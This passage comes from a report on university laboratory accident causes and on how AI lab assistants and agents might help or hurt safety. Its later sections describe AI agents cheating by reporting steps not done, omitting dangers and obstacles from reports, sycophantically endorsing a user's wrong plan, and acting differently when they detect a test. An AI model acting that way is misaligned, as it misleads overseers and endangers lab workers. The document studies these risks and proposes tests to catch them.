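|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe act | 18 | 7 |
| Improper operation | 15 | 3 |
| Operation that broke a rule | 8 | 4 |
| Any unsafe condition | 4 | 16 |
| Short circuit or ageing wiring | 1 | 9 |
| Badly stored chemicals or waste | 1 | 5 |

The claim that human error causes most laboratory accidents therefore fits these explosions but not these fires. The most common cause of fire in this group was wiring, which seldom comes up when a researcher asks for help with an experiment, so an assistant that only reviews protocols would miss it.

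Gao and colleagues counted only the last of the model's four stages. They call weak management the fundamental cause of accidents and poor safety culture the root cause, but don't say how many of the 42 cases involved either. Chen (2026) used the same model to sort the causes of 35 Chinese laboratory accidents into immediate, indirect, radical and root, and also concluded that the root causes lie in safety culture and management. The model places root causes there before anyone examines an accident, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

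In *Current challenges of university laboratory*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied the model to 64 university accidents, along with a method for tracing how one cause leads to another. Gaulin's *The Human Factors Influencing Safety Risks in the Lab* evidently describes the same study, which it calls a review of fires and explosions. Unsafe acts were the most frequent contributors, but they were closely tied to poor training, weak supervision and badly defined procedures, which matches the Texas Tech and UCLA accidents well.

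The Chinese collections overlap and probably share many accidents, so they don't confirm one another as independent studies would. Guo, Ding and colleagues gathered 137 accidents from 2004 to 2024 in *Statistical Analysis and Countermeasures of Laboratory Accidents in Chinese Universities* (2026), and found that improper or rule-breaking operation was the most common cause. A study of 110 accidents from 2001 to 2018 also found that human factors were mainly to blame, according to Caixin's *Most University Lab Accidents in China Caused by Human Error, Study Finds* (2022). Zhang, Meng and colleagues, citing 176 accidents from 1984 to 2024, instead emphasize management defects. These conclusions can all be right, because a student's mistake and a manager's neglect can contribute to the same accident.

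### Fatigue

#### How often anyone records it

None of these counts includes fatigue. Gopalaswami and Han had no code for fatigue or haste, although they mention a student rushing a task as a typical reason for a spill. Gao and colleagues write that people continue experiments when tired and that this led to some late-night accidents, but they don't say how many. The CDC's investigators looked into workload, and they reported haste but not fatigue.

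When a database has no cases of fatigue, it is most likely because nobody checked. An investigator would have to find out when the person last slept and how long they had been working, and news stories about fires rarely include those details. At Iowa State, some of the older injury reports are only a few words long, such as "Hurt right knee". Fatigue could have contributed to many of these accidents or to very few.

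#### Long hours in other workplaces

Better measurements exist outside research laboratories. Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, reviewed 22 studies, mostly of health workers, drivers and factory staff. They compared the risk of accidents, injuries and near misses for people working longer and shorter hours. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and 1.24 means 24% more risk. These are the results after they excluded the studies most open to bias:

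| Longer hours | Compared with | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 8 hours a day | 8 or fewer | 0.93 | 0.72–1.19 |
| More than 12 hours a day | 8 or fewer | 1.24 | 1.11–1.40 |
| 41–48 hours a week | 35–40 | 1.02 | 0.92–1.13 |
| 49–54 hours a week | 35–40 | 1.02 | 0.97–1.07 |
| More than 55 hours a week | Shorter weeks | 1.24 | 0.98–1.57 |

Only the result for days longer than 12 hours clearly differs from 1. If long hours really caused that difference, they would account for about 19% of the incidents among people working such days:

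(1.24 − 1) ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.19

The other 81% would have happened anyway. So even when an investigator finds that someone had worked 13 hours, tiredness may not have caused the accident.

Matre and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. Fifteen of the 22 studies included people who worked evenings or nights, which makes it hard to separate the effects of long hours from those of working late. None looked specifically at research laboratories. If the findings apply there, an assistant would have some reason to suggest postponing a dangerous step after 13 hours at work, but little after nine.

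#### Needlestick injuries and medical errors

Hospital work resembles laboratory work most closely when staff handle needles and blades. One study in the review found that medical interns had 1.61 times the risk of a sharps injury after more than 20 hours at work, compared with fewer than 12. *The Effects of the 80-hour Workweek on Occupational Hazards* reports that 63.8% of interns mentioned a lapse in concentration when explaining their injuries, and 31% mentioned fatigue. The fatigue figure may be too low, because tired people can lose concentration without blaming tiredness, or too high, because fatigue is easier to admit than carelessness.

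In the same paper, a survey of trainee neurosurgeons found a higher rate of needlestick injuries after US hospitals tightened their limits on working hours in 2011, with more of the injuries during emergencies. If long hours were the main cause, the rate should have fallen, and the paper concludes that other factors must contribute. Haste is an obvious candidate. In *The Prevalence of Accidental Needle Stick Injury and their Reporting*, a study of orthopaedic wards in Malaysia, staff gave hurrying, tiredness and inexperience as reasons for their injuries. Shorter shifts may increase haste if people have to fit the same work into less time.

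The effects on medical errors look larger. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* compared each intern's months with and without very long shifts, using 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 interns. In months with five or more such shifts, the odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 7.5 times as high as in months with none. But the interns themselves decided which errors were due to fatigue, and they knew how long they had worked.

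A trial described in *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* avoided this problem by assigning interns to schedules at random. Those who kept the traditional long shifts slept 5.8 hours less per week and made 35.9% more serious errors. This is good evidence that fatigue makes skilled people less reliable, although Matre and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias, and the errors harmed patients rather than staff.

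#### Estimates for a university laboratory

*An investigation into accidents in laboratories in universities in China* (He, Kuai and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often 23 students would make mistakes while operating a high-pressure reactor. It used two methods from industry, which start with a standard error rate for each kind of action and multiply it to allow for conditions such as poor training. One method multiplies the rate by 1.2 for night work, and the other multiplies it by 5 if the person is in a poor state to work.

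These multipliers are assumptions in the methods and were not measured in tired students. They also had no effect on the results, because the team rated the work as daytime and the students as fit. The study therefore provides no evidence about fatigue.

The two methods gave average error probabilities of 6.2% and 38.4% for the same students. He and his colleagues preferred the lower figure because it was closer to their rough estimate of 2% from the laboratory's injury records. They got that estimate by assuming 300 harmless mistakes for every 29 minor injuries, a ratio from an old survey of industrial accidents. A laboratory shouldn't use any of these numbers to decide when people are too tired to work.

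### Supervision and working alone

A single code for "supervision" can hide the difference between an absent supervisor and an absent colleague. Sangji wasn't alone at UCLA, but the other person in the room couldn't have corrected her technique. At Texas Tech, two students worked on the oversized batch together without either PI knowing. A rule requiring two people in the laboratory wouldn't have helped in either case.

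Working alone matters most after something goes wrong. In December 2015, a hydrogen tank exploded at Tsinghua University and injured the leg of Meng Xiangjian, a postdoctoral researcher working alone in the laboratory. He died in the fire that followed, according to Chemistry World's *Postdoc's death in university chemistry department reflects wider safety problems*. A colleague probably couldn't have prevented the explosion, but might have got him out or become a second victim.

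After an explosion at Chongqing University killed one person and injured three, Westlake University told its laboratories in *Safety Reminders* (2026) to have two people present for dangerous and overnight experiments. At least four people must have been near the explosion, so working alone doesn't seem to have been the problem. The accident is therefore poor evidence for the rule, though the rule may still be sensible.

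The collections contain little information about how often people work alone or without supervision. Gopalaswami and Han had no code for either. Gao and colleagues list working alone and leaving experiments unattended among common unsafe acts, but count them only within broader groups, if at all. As with fatigue, a missing entry doesn't show that someone else was there.

In *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, Ménard and Trant (2020) note that some supervisors still admire trainees who work alone at all hours. If working this way is common, it will appear in many accident reports even if it adds no risk.

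An older study covered 574 accidents at 13 institutions in Colorado between 1966 and 1984. Of these, 81% happened in teaching laboratories and 13% in research laboratories. These raw numbers can be misleading about the effect of supervision. Teaching laboratories normally have an instructor in the room, but their larger share of accidents is more likely due to their many beginners. Most of the accidents happened in the afternoon, probably because that was when classes met.

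### Procedures, training and near misses

Surveys can show how laboratories work when nothing has gone wrong, which accident reports can't. *From Survey to Action* (2026), published in the journal *Safety*, analysed answers from 245 laboratory workers at one large US university:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the laboratory use SOPs? | 85% said yes (91% of graduate students, 69% of staff) |
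| Does it document near misses? | 68% said yes |
| Was online safety training easy to find? | 75% said yes |
| Was the training helpful and sufficient? | 88% of those who used it said yes |
| Are safety audits helpful? | 89% of those familiar with them said yes |
| Is the laboratory safe? | 96% said yes |

Missing SOPs and unrecorded near misses are therefore fairly common at this university, so Texas Tech was probably not unusual in lacking a written procedure. But a laboratory that had drifted far from its SOP could still answer yes to the first question. The near-miss question has a similar limit, since the researchers in Hawaii discussed the ignition in the small vessel the day it happened and the tank still exploded.

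More than half of the respondents described their work as moderate or high risk, yet nearly all considered their laboratory safe. *From Survey to Action* suggests that people may have got used to the danger. They may just have meant that their precautions were good enough for risky work. The survey didn't collect accident rates, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The survey found no significant link between working hours and whether people considered their laboratory safe. This provides almost no evidence about fatigue, because only 10 people called their laboratory unsafe. About 17% of respondents worked more than 40 hours a week in the laboratory, so one or two of the 10 would be expected to come from that group if there were no link. Even if long hours doubled that number, the survey would probably not have detected the effect.

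Hazard evaluation is often missing too. In a survey that Ménard and Trant cite, only 18% of academic researchers reported assessing risks before an experiment, compared with 43% in industry. Of the academic researchers, 70% had received safety training, but only 26% had received it within 30 days of starting experiments. Sangji first used tert-butyllithium four days after she joined her laboratory. These figures don't show whether earlier training would change what people do.

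*Analysis and Management of Laboratory Safety Causes in Universities* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tabulates 1,919 "accident causes" at a Chinese university, but these were hazards found during inspections, not causes of actual accidents. They included 396 problems with protective equipment, 170 with unlabelled reagents, and 31 with missing operating procedures for ovens and other heaters. As in Hawaii, inspectors can spot such hazards much more easily than an unreviewed change to an experiment.

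### Why the percentages can't be added or compared

Gopalaswami and Han allowed one cause per incident, while Gao and colleagues allowed several, so Gao's figures for unsafe acts and conditions add up to 112%. For an accident like UCLA's, a coder using the one-cause system could reasonably choose handling, training or protective equipment, and the statistics would omit the other two. They would omit supervision whichever cause the coder chose, because the system has no code for it.

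The studies also define their categories differently. Breaking a procedure accounts for 3% of incidents in one study and 12 of the 40 fires and explosions in the other. Much of this gap may come from Gopalaswami and Han's definition, which requires the person to have known the procedure and chosen not to follow it. News stories rarely establish what someone knew. Even simple categories can be misapplied. The original records at Iowa State classified only 109 of 208 injuries caused by animals as animal injuries, and listed many of the others as bruises or sprains.

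People who classify accident causes also tend to favour human error. Gao and colleagues introduce their model with an old survey that attributed 88% of 75,000 industrial accidents to unsafe acts and only 10% to unsafe conditions. The accidents they studied don't fit that pattern. Ménard and Trant argue that blaming victims makes people see investigations as punishment and report less. If so, later studies will have even less information about why people acted as they did.

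Underreporting is considerable. In the reviewed studies, 25–38% of laboratory workers had been involved in an accident or injury that they hadn't reported to their supervisor. This figure can't be used to correct the accident totals because it counts people rather than accidents. The unreported accidents are also unlikely to be a random sample, since fires and explosions attract emergency crews and the press, while a student who cuts corners and gets away with it has good reason to keep quiet.

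The most serious gap is that none of these collections counts the work done without an accident. Guo and colleagues found that 60.19% of accidents happened between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., about three times as many per hour as in the rest of the day, but the risk to each person depends on how many people were working. If ten times as many people were at work during those eight hours, each person's hourly risk would be about 3.3 times higher outside them. If only twice as many were, the risk outside them would be about a third lower.

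Ménard and Trant found no organisation that compiles the yearly number of accidents in academic laboratories, and no study of how researchers' knowledge or experience affects their chance of having one. The lack of such a study matters for AI benchmarks because people who argue for testing knowledge assume that it lowers this chance. Developers also cannot use the existing percentages to decide how many questions each topic deserves, because a test based on the 128 news reports would devote 40% of its questions to storage and handling and none to fatigue, supervision or scale-up.

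The table below shows how often the collections record each cause and how far the evidence supports it.

| Cause | How often it is recorded | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improper handling or operation | 40% of 128 incidents; 15 of 18 explosions and 3 of 22 fires | Good that it is a common immediate cause; weak on the reasons for it |
| Faulty equipment or wiring | 14% of 128 incidents; wiring or short circuits in 9 of 22 fires | Moderate, especially for fires |
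| Breaking a rule or procedure | 3% of 128 incidents; 8 of 18 explosions and 4 of 22 fires | Weak, because definitions differ |
| Lack of training or of a procedure | 6% of 128 incidents | Weak as a frequency; detailed support from single accidents |
| Missing protective equipment | 2% of 128 incidents | Weak as a cause; better as something that makes injuries worse |
| Weak supervision | No code in the 128 incidents; repeatedly noted among 64 accidents | Weak as a frequency; strong in some single accidents |
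| Working alone | Named but not counted | Very weak; single accidents only |
| Fatigue | Named but not counted | Low certainty, from hospitals and other workplaces; almost none from research laboratories |
| Haste | No code | Strong for the CDC in 2014; otherwise mainly what injured people report |
| Scale-up without review | No code | Strong for Texas Tech; no frequency |
| Near misses not acted on | No code; 32% of surveyed workers said their laboratory didn't document near misses | Strong for Hawaii; no frequency |

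## Whether knowing a safety rule leads people and AI agents to follow it

Ménard and Trant found no study of whether researchers who know more have fewer laboratory accidents, but psychologists have studied similar questions in factories, hospitals and other workplaces. Workers who know more about safety tend to behave more safely, though the evidence that they get hurt less often is much weaker. Similarly, an AI model that scores high on a knowledge test may still make poor predictions about real experiments.

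### Knowledge and injuries in other workplaces

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies to calculate correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. In the table, "safety climate" means how seriously employees think their organisation takes safety.

| Link | Correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge and safe behaviour | 0.61 | 9 samples, 2,893 people |
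| Motivation to be safe and safe behaviour | 0.57 | 5 samples, 1,393 people |
| Safe behaviour and accidents or injuries | −0.31 | 6 samples, 1,876 people |
| Safety knowledge and accidents or injuries | −0.11 | 3 samples, 461 people |
| One person's view of the safety climate and accidents or injuries | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
| A group's shared view of the safety climate and accidents or injuries | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |

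The studies in the fourth row covered only 461 people, too few to tell whether knowledge has a useful effect on accidents or none. If knowledge prevented accidents only by making people behave more safely, the expected correlation would be about −0.19 (0.61 × −0.31). The 95% confidence interval for the measured correlation runs from −0.33 to 0.12, which includes both −0.19 and zero.

The much larger figure for safety climate in the last row can't be compared fairly with the figure for knowledge, because averaging over a whole group removes much of the luck that decides which individual gets hurt. Among individuals, the correlation for safety climate was only −0.14, about the same as for knowledge. An accident can also lower people's opinion of their employer, and only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time.

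The evidence for a strong link between knowledge and behaviour also has weaknesses. In most of these studies, workers rated their own knowledge and behaviour, so someone who likes to appear careful could score high on both. Christian and colleagues found no clear sign of this problem in the studies of safety climate, but they didn't run the same check for knowledge.

People who know more about safety also tend to care more about it (the correlation between knowledge and motivation was 0.66), so part of the apparent effect of knowledge may come from motivation. This is a reason not to apply the 0.61 figure to AI models. A worker who has made the effort to learn the rules has probably also decided to follow them, but a developer can add thousands of safety facts to a model's training data without changing what the model does when a task becomes difficult.

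### Whether training prevents injuries

Training studies are better evidence of cause and effect because researchers change what people know and then see what happens. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 of them. Its effect sizes give the improvement in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. The last column converts these into percentages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A value of 50% would mean that training had no effect.

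| Outcome | Effect size | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outperform |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1.18 | 88% |
| Using the training at work | 0.61 | 73% |
| Overall safety indicators | 0.26 | 60% |
| Health and well-being | 0.15 | 56% |

The training's effect shrinks at each step away from the classroom. Some of this is inevitable, since injuries also depend on equipment, colleagues and luck. The rows may also draw on different studies, so the table doesn't follow one group of trainees from the exam to the workplace. Still, anyone who judged the training by its effect on learning would greatly overestimate its effect on health.

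Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, found a similar drop across 100 samples. Training improved safety knowledge by 0.87 but "safety participation" by only 0.25. Participation means voluntary acts, such as taking the initiative to make work safer. The Texas Tech researcher who objected to the larger batches did something of this kind, as does anyone who voluntarily reports a near miss. The true gains may be smaller, because 59 of the samples compared people before and after training without a control group.

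Hutchinson and colleagues found only three training studies that reported accidents or injuries, too few to analyse. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, which covered 22 randomised trials. They found strong evidence that training changes behaviour but not enough that it prevents injuries and illness. They recommend that employers keep training people but not expect large effects on health.

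Other research is more encouraging. In a French study of 755 young workers, those who had learned about workplace safety at school had about half the injury rate of those who hadn't, according to *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*. But the study did not assign workers to lessons at random, so the difference may have other causes. For example, schools that teach safety may also send their students to safer employers.

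The method of training also seems to matter. Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, grouped 95 studies, with 20,991 participants, by how engaging the training was. The least engaging methods were lectures, pamphlets and videos, the middle group included feedback and programmed instruction, and the most engaging methods had people practise the work itself. More engaging training brought larger gains in knowledge and fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* reports that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging.

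This seems to conflict with Robson's finding on injuries, but Robson and colleagues accepted only randomised trials, while Burke and colleagues combined quasi-experiments, in which the groups may have differed from the start. In a later analysis of 113 studies, Burke (2011) found that hands-on training had a particularly clear advantage when the hazards were severe.

An AI assistant that answers a question with a page of text is probably closest to a pamphlet. One that asks a student to explain a plan and then comments on it is closer to feedback, the middle group. Neither gives the student practice in holding a syringe, so a laboratory that replaced supervised practice with an assistant could make its people better informed but less skilled.

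### What laboratory training leaves out

The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a report on safety in university chemistry, found that formal safety education often consists only of generic training, much of it online. Universities then test what people have learned with written or online questions. The report suggested using mock situations instead, in which a trainer tells the researcher to clean up a spill or asks whether an apparatus is ready to use. These two kinds of test differ in much the same way as those in LABSHIELD, where models scored an average of 32 points lower when doing a task than when answering questions.

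Even experienced students may not know how to reassess the risks when an important part of an experiment changes, or may not realise that a procedure they have often done without trouble is dangerous. Both problems contributed to the Texas Tech explosion. The committee also suggests a possible reason why people are unprepared for scale-up in particular. Some universities have moved their undergraduate classes to very small quantities to reduce waste and danger, so students may arrive in a research laboratory with no experience of larger reactions.

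Students may also avoid asking about safety because they worry about what their adviser will think of them. Some told the committee they felt they couldn't raise concerns without bad consequences for themselves. Others saw time spent on safety as time taken from their dissertation. These findings come largely from presentations and the committee's own experience, so they don't show how common the problem is.

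A student who is embarrassed to ask a PI a question may be happy to ask a chatbot. One of the main benefits of AI assistants could be that people ask questions they now keep to themselves. But when a student asks a PI a basic question, the PI learns that the student needs closer supervision. If the student asks an assistant instead, the PI may never find out.

### How far people trust AI advice

For *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou and colleagues surveyed Notre Dame graduate students. More than 30% rated their trust in AI suggestions at least 3 out of 5, which Zhou and colleagues call moderate to high trust. They warn that researchers may follow unsafe advice. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so if the share was only a little over 30%, most of the students rated their trust below 3.

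The survey can't show whether that is too much trust or too little. Students can be endangered by ignoring a correct warning or by following a wrong instruction, so the right level of trust depends on how often the assistant is right about the kind of question they ask. People may also act differently from how they answer a survey. Someone who rates AI a 2 could still follow its advice when nobody else is around to ask.

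Researchers could measure this more directly by giving people a mix of right and wrong advice and counting how often they follow each. The wrong advice would have to be plausible. Zhou and colleagues found that models most often failed multiple-choice questions because they misjudged which danger mattered most. In the longer scenarios, models often overemphasised one serious hazard and neglected others. This kind of error is hard for a novice to notice, because everything in the answer may be true.

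A model that agrees too readily makes the problem worse. Han and colleagues found that small models sometimes accepted a wrong answer because the user had endorsed it. If a student describes a plan confidently, the model may repeat it in better prose, and the student may take this as independent support.

#### What a trial would have to measure

The most useful evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign novices to do real laboratory work with or without an AI assistant. Such experiments can easily measure whether people finish their tasks or get good results. Cong's smart goggles, for example, helped junior scientists produce work that looked like an expert's. But better results don't necessarily mean safer work. Someone who gets a reaction to work on the first attempt may have done it without eye protection, and may move on sooner to something more dangerous.

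A trial that measured injuries would have to be very large. Iowa State's employees reported about 1.24 laboratory injuries per 100 people each year. At that rate, a year-long trial would need about 3,750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant had halved injuries. Detecting an effect on deaths or explosions would take far more people.

A smaller trial could have observers count unsafe acts, such as working with an unclamped bottle, and record how often each group missed a planted hazard or consulted a supervisor. The correlation of −0.31 between safe behaviour and accidents suggests that these outcomes are reasonable but far from perfect substitutes for injuries.

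### Predicting what happens in the flask

Predicting the result of a real experiment is one step from knowledge towards practice for an AI model. The reaction test in *onepot-Bench 0* consists of 640 reactions from the developers' own laboratory, 80 in each of eight classes. The model received the ingredients and conditions of each reaction and had to predict whether the reaction had produced the intended substance. Half of them had, so guessing would score 50%.

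| | Basic questions about molecules | Predicting reaction results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, high effort | 96% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 96% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 93% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 87% | 52% |
| Simple statistical model | – | 76% |

The Claude Fable 5 figure for basic questions includes Claude Opus 5's answers where Fable 5 refused. Higher "effort", meaning more reasoning before answering, improved the answers to the basic questions but not the predictions. Calculating a molecule's weight takes careful arithmetic, while predicting a reaction depends more on experience of similar ones.

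The best score, 65%, is clearly better than guessing but well below the simple statistical model's 76%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the developers trained the statistical model on their own laboratory's results, which the AI models had never seen. But this suggests that, for a laboratory choosing an assistant, access to good records of the laboratory's past experiments might help more than a model with a higher exam score.

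Most of the models predicted success too often, though the Claude models were the main exception. The test didn't measure whether models underestimate danger, and a failed reaction usually isn't dangerous. But if a reaction doesn't start when a chemist expects it to, unreacted material can build up in the flask and then react all at once. An assistant that is confident the reaction will work gives the chemist less reason to watch for this.

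In a second task, the models saw 95 pairs of reactions that differed only in the catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction, and had to pick the catalyst that had worked. No model did significantly better than guessing. With so few pairs, a score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the models could have a modest ability that the task didn't detect. Models released since these tests may also do better on both tasks.

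### Right once and right every time

A benchmark usually reports how often a model is right on average, but a laboratory also needs to know whether the model will still be right when someone else asks the same question in different words. In the refusal tests in *onepot-Bench 0*, which asked how to make drugs, poisons and other restricted or dangerous substances, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 53% of requests that gave the molecule as a string of symbols and 86% of those that gave its registry number. These figures exclude partial answers and molecules that the model failed to identify. Advice on preventing accidents may be just as sensitive to wording, but the benchmark didn't test that.

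Even a model that is nearly always right will sometimes fail when people ask repeatedly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row about 86% of the time:

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

Real errors are probably not independent, since some questions are harder and some wordings more confusing than others. An average score also doesn't show how bad the worst answers are, and those matter most for safety because one wrong answer about mixing waste can cause an explosion, even after 97 correct ones.

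Inconsistency is especially risky when someone wants a particular answer. Suppose a student wants to skip a safety step and asks an assistant for permission, rewording the question after each refusal. If the assistant wrongly agrees 3% of the time, independently on each try, the chance that it agrees at least once is about 9% in three tries and about 26% in ten. The student might not think of this as cheating, because rewording a question is also a normal way to get a clearer answer.

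### Cheating and unmentioned obstacles

An AI agent carries out the work, so it can skip a step as well as give bad advice about one. Even a low rate of cheating would matter in a busy laboratory. For example, if an agent cheated in 1% of runs, it would cheat about five times in 500 runs, and the laboratory might not know which runs were affected.

An AI agent that cheats by reporting work it hasn't properly done resembles a person who skips a step. The CDC scientist described cleaning the cabinet between working with two viruses, but door and freezer records showed there was too little time for the whole job. Records of an agent's actions could similarly reveal a mismatch between what it reported and what it did. A log like LabGuard's would also have to show which required steps never took place to catch an omission.

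The CDC scientist was hurrying to a meeting. When an agent breaks a rule it knows, a more likely cause is training that rewards finished tasks, since an agent can sometimes earn the reward without doing the work. If so, better checks during training might solve the problem, but giving the agent more time wouldn't.

#### Leaving out what went wrong

Agents can also finish a task without mentioning a danger. When Kimi K3 completed a harmful step in the *SEAM* tests of agents working on a computer, its messages almost never mentioned a risk. An agent might also fail to report an obstacle, such as a missing file or a broken sensor. A laboratory would need to test for these omissions separately, because an agent that never cheats could still write incomplete reports.

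An obstacle that an agent doesn't report is much like an unreported near miss. Suppose an agent can't read the temperature sensor while preparing a solution, but the solution turns out fine and the agent reports a successful run without mentioning the sensor. Nobody repairs it, so if a reaction overheats in the next run, the laboratory gets no warning. The CDC team leader's delay in reporting the contamination similarly left the second team without a warning.

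People often don't report an event because they fear blame or don't think it counts. An agent may leave something out simply because nobody asked for it, so better instructions might help. A laboratory could tell an agent to list every missing reading, substitution and repeated step, even when the result looks good, though someone would still have to read the list.

#### Why results from software tasks may not carry over to laboratories

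An agent that cheats in 4% of software tasks wouldn't necessarily skip 4% of the safety steps in a laboratory, because software tasks differ from laboratory work in ways that could raise or lower the rate.

Many software tasks end with an automatic check, and an agent can cheat by satisfying the check without solving the problem. Laboratory work often has no such check for safety. For example, a sample looks the same whether or not someone cleaned the cabinet first. This removes one reason to cheat but also makes a skipped step harder to discover. Physical equipment can limit the damage, since a locked valve stays shut whatever the agent reports. But nobody can undo a chemical release the way a programmer can usually restore a deleted file.

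Agents may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. If that makes them more careful, they could cheat more often in ordinary use. A simulated laboratory with obviously dangerous chemicals might look even more like a test than a software task does.

A better experiment would give agents long, dull laboratory procedures in which one safety step is impossible to complete, such as taking a reading from a broken sensor. An agent would pass if it stopped or reported the problem. Using harmless materials would make this safe to try with real equipment, and human technicians could follow the same procedures for comparison.

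### How an assistant could make accidents more likely

#### Replacing a question to the PI

An assistant can prevent some accidents and still leave a laboratory less safe if people consult it instead of someone better placed to help. Suppose students make 100 dangerous plans. Without an assistant, they take 40 to the PI, who stops 36. With an assistant, they take only 10 to the PI, who stops 9, and 60 to the assistant, which warns them about 30. If they heed half of those warnings, 24 plans are stopped in total, 12 fewer than without the assistant.

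| | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the PI stops | 36 | 9 |
| Plans the assistant stops | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 24 |

The total number of dangerous plans stopped falls by a third, even though the assistant stops 15. Counting only those 15 would make the assistant look successful. To make up for the missing conversations with the PI, it would have to notice the danger in 90% of the plans it sees.

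The assistant could do better by sending people to the PI. If it told all 60 students to show the PI their plans and 40 of them did, the PI would stop 36 of those plans as well as the original 9, for a total of 45. This would take more of the PI's time, and the National Research Council notes that PIs already have little time to spend in their laboratories. If the assistant referred every trivial question, the PI would soon stop cooperating.

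The numbers would also differ in a laboratory where students rarely talk to the PI. An AI assistant there would have few conversations to replace, so even a mediocre assistant could help.

#### Making unfamiliar work seem manageable

The difficulty of a procedure sometimes protects people. A student who can't work out how to run an unfamiliar reaction has to ask someone who can, and that person may point out a danger. If an AI assistant supplies a clear, complete procedure, the student no longer needs to ask and can start work beyond their skill. The instructions can't show them how a syringe plunger feels when it sticks.

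This risk grows as models improve. Good instructions can take a novice as far as the dangerous step, whereas poor ones often fail early. So a model could become more accurate and score higher on every knowledge test while exposing more beginners to hazards they can't handle. Whether this outweighs the benefit of better advice is unknown, and probably depends on how much supervised practice the laboratory provides.

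An AI assistant could reduce the risk by asking what the student has done before. A student who has never handled a liquid that ignites in air needs to practise the transfer under supervision with a harmless liquid before getting the full procedure.

#### Advising without knowing the quantity

The request to scale up an explosive at Texas Tech would have included the new amount, but many questions don't include any amount. Suppose a student asks whether they can keep liquid nitrogen in a small storeroom. Liquid nitrogen turns into roughly 700 times its volume of gas as it warms, and the gas pushes out the air people need to breathe, even though it isn't toxic or flammable.

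In a closed room of 30 cubic metres, 1 litre of liquid nitrogen would lower the oxygen level from about 20.9% to 20.4% as it evaporated, which is harmless. Ten litres could lower it to about 16%, well below the 19.5% at which OSHA considers air short of oxygen. The answer "Yes, with normal precautions" might be reasonable for 1 litre, but following it with 10 litres could kill someone. Before answering, the assistant needs to ask how much nitrogen there will be, how large the room is and whether it has ventilation.
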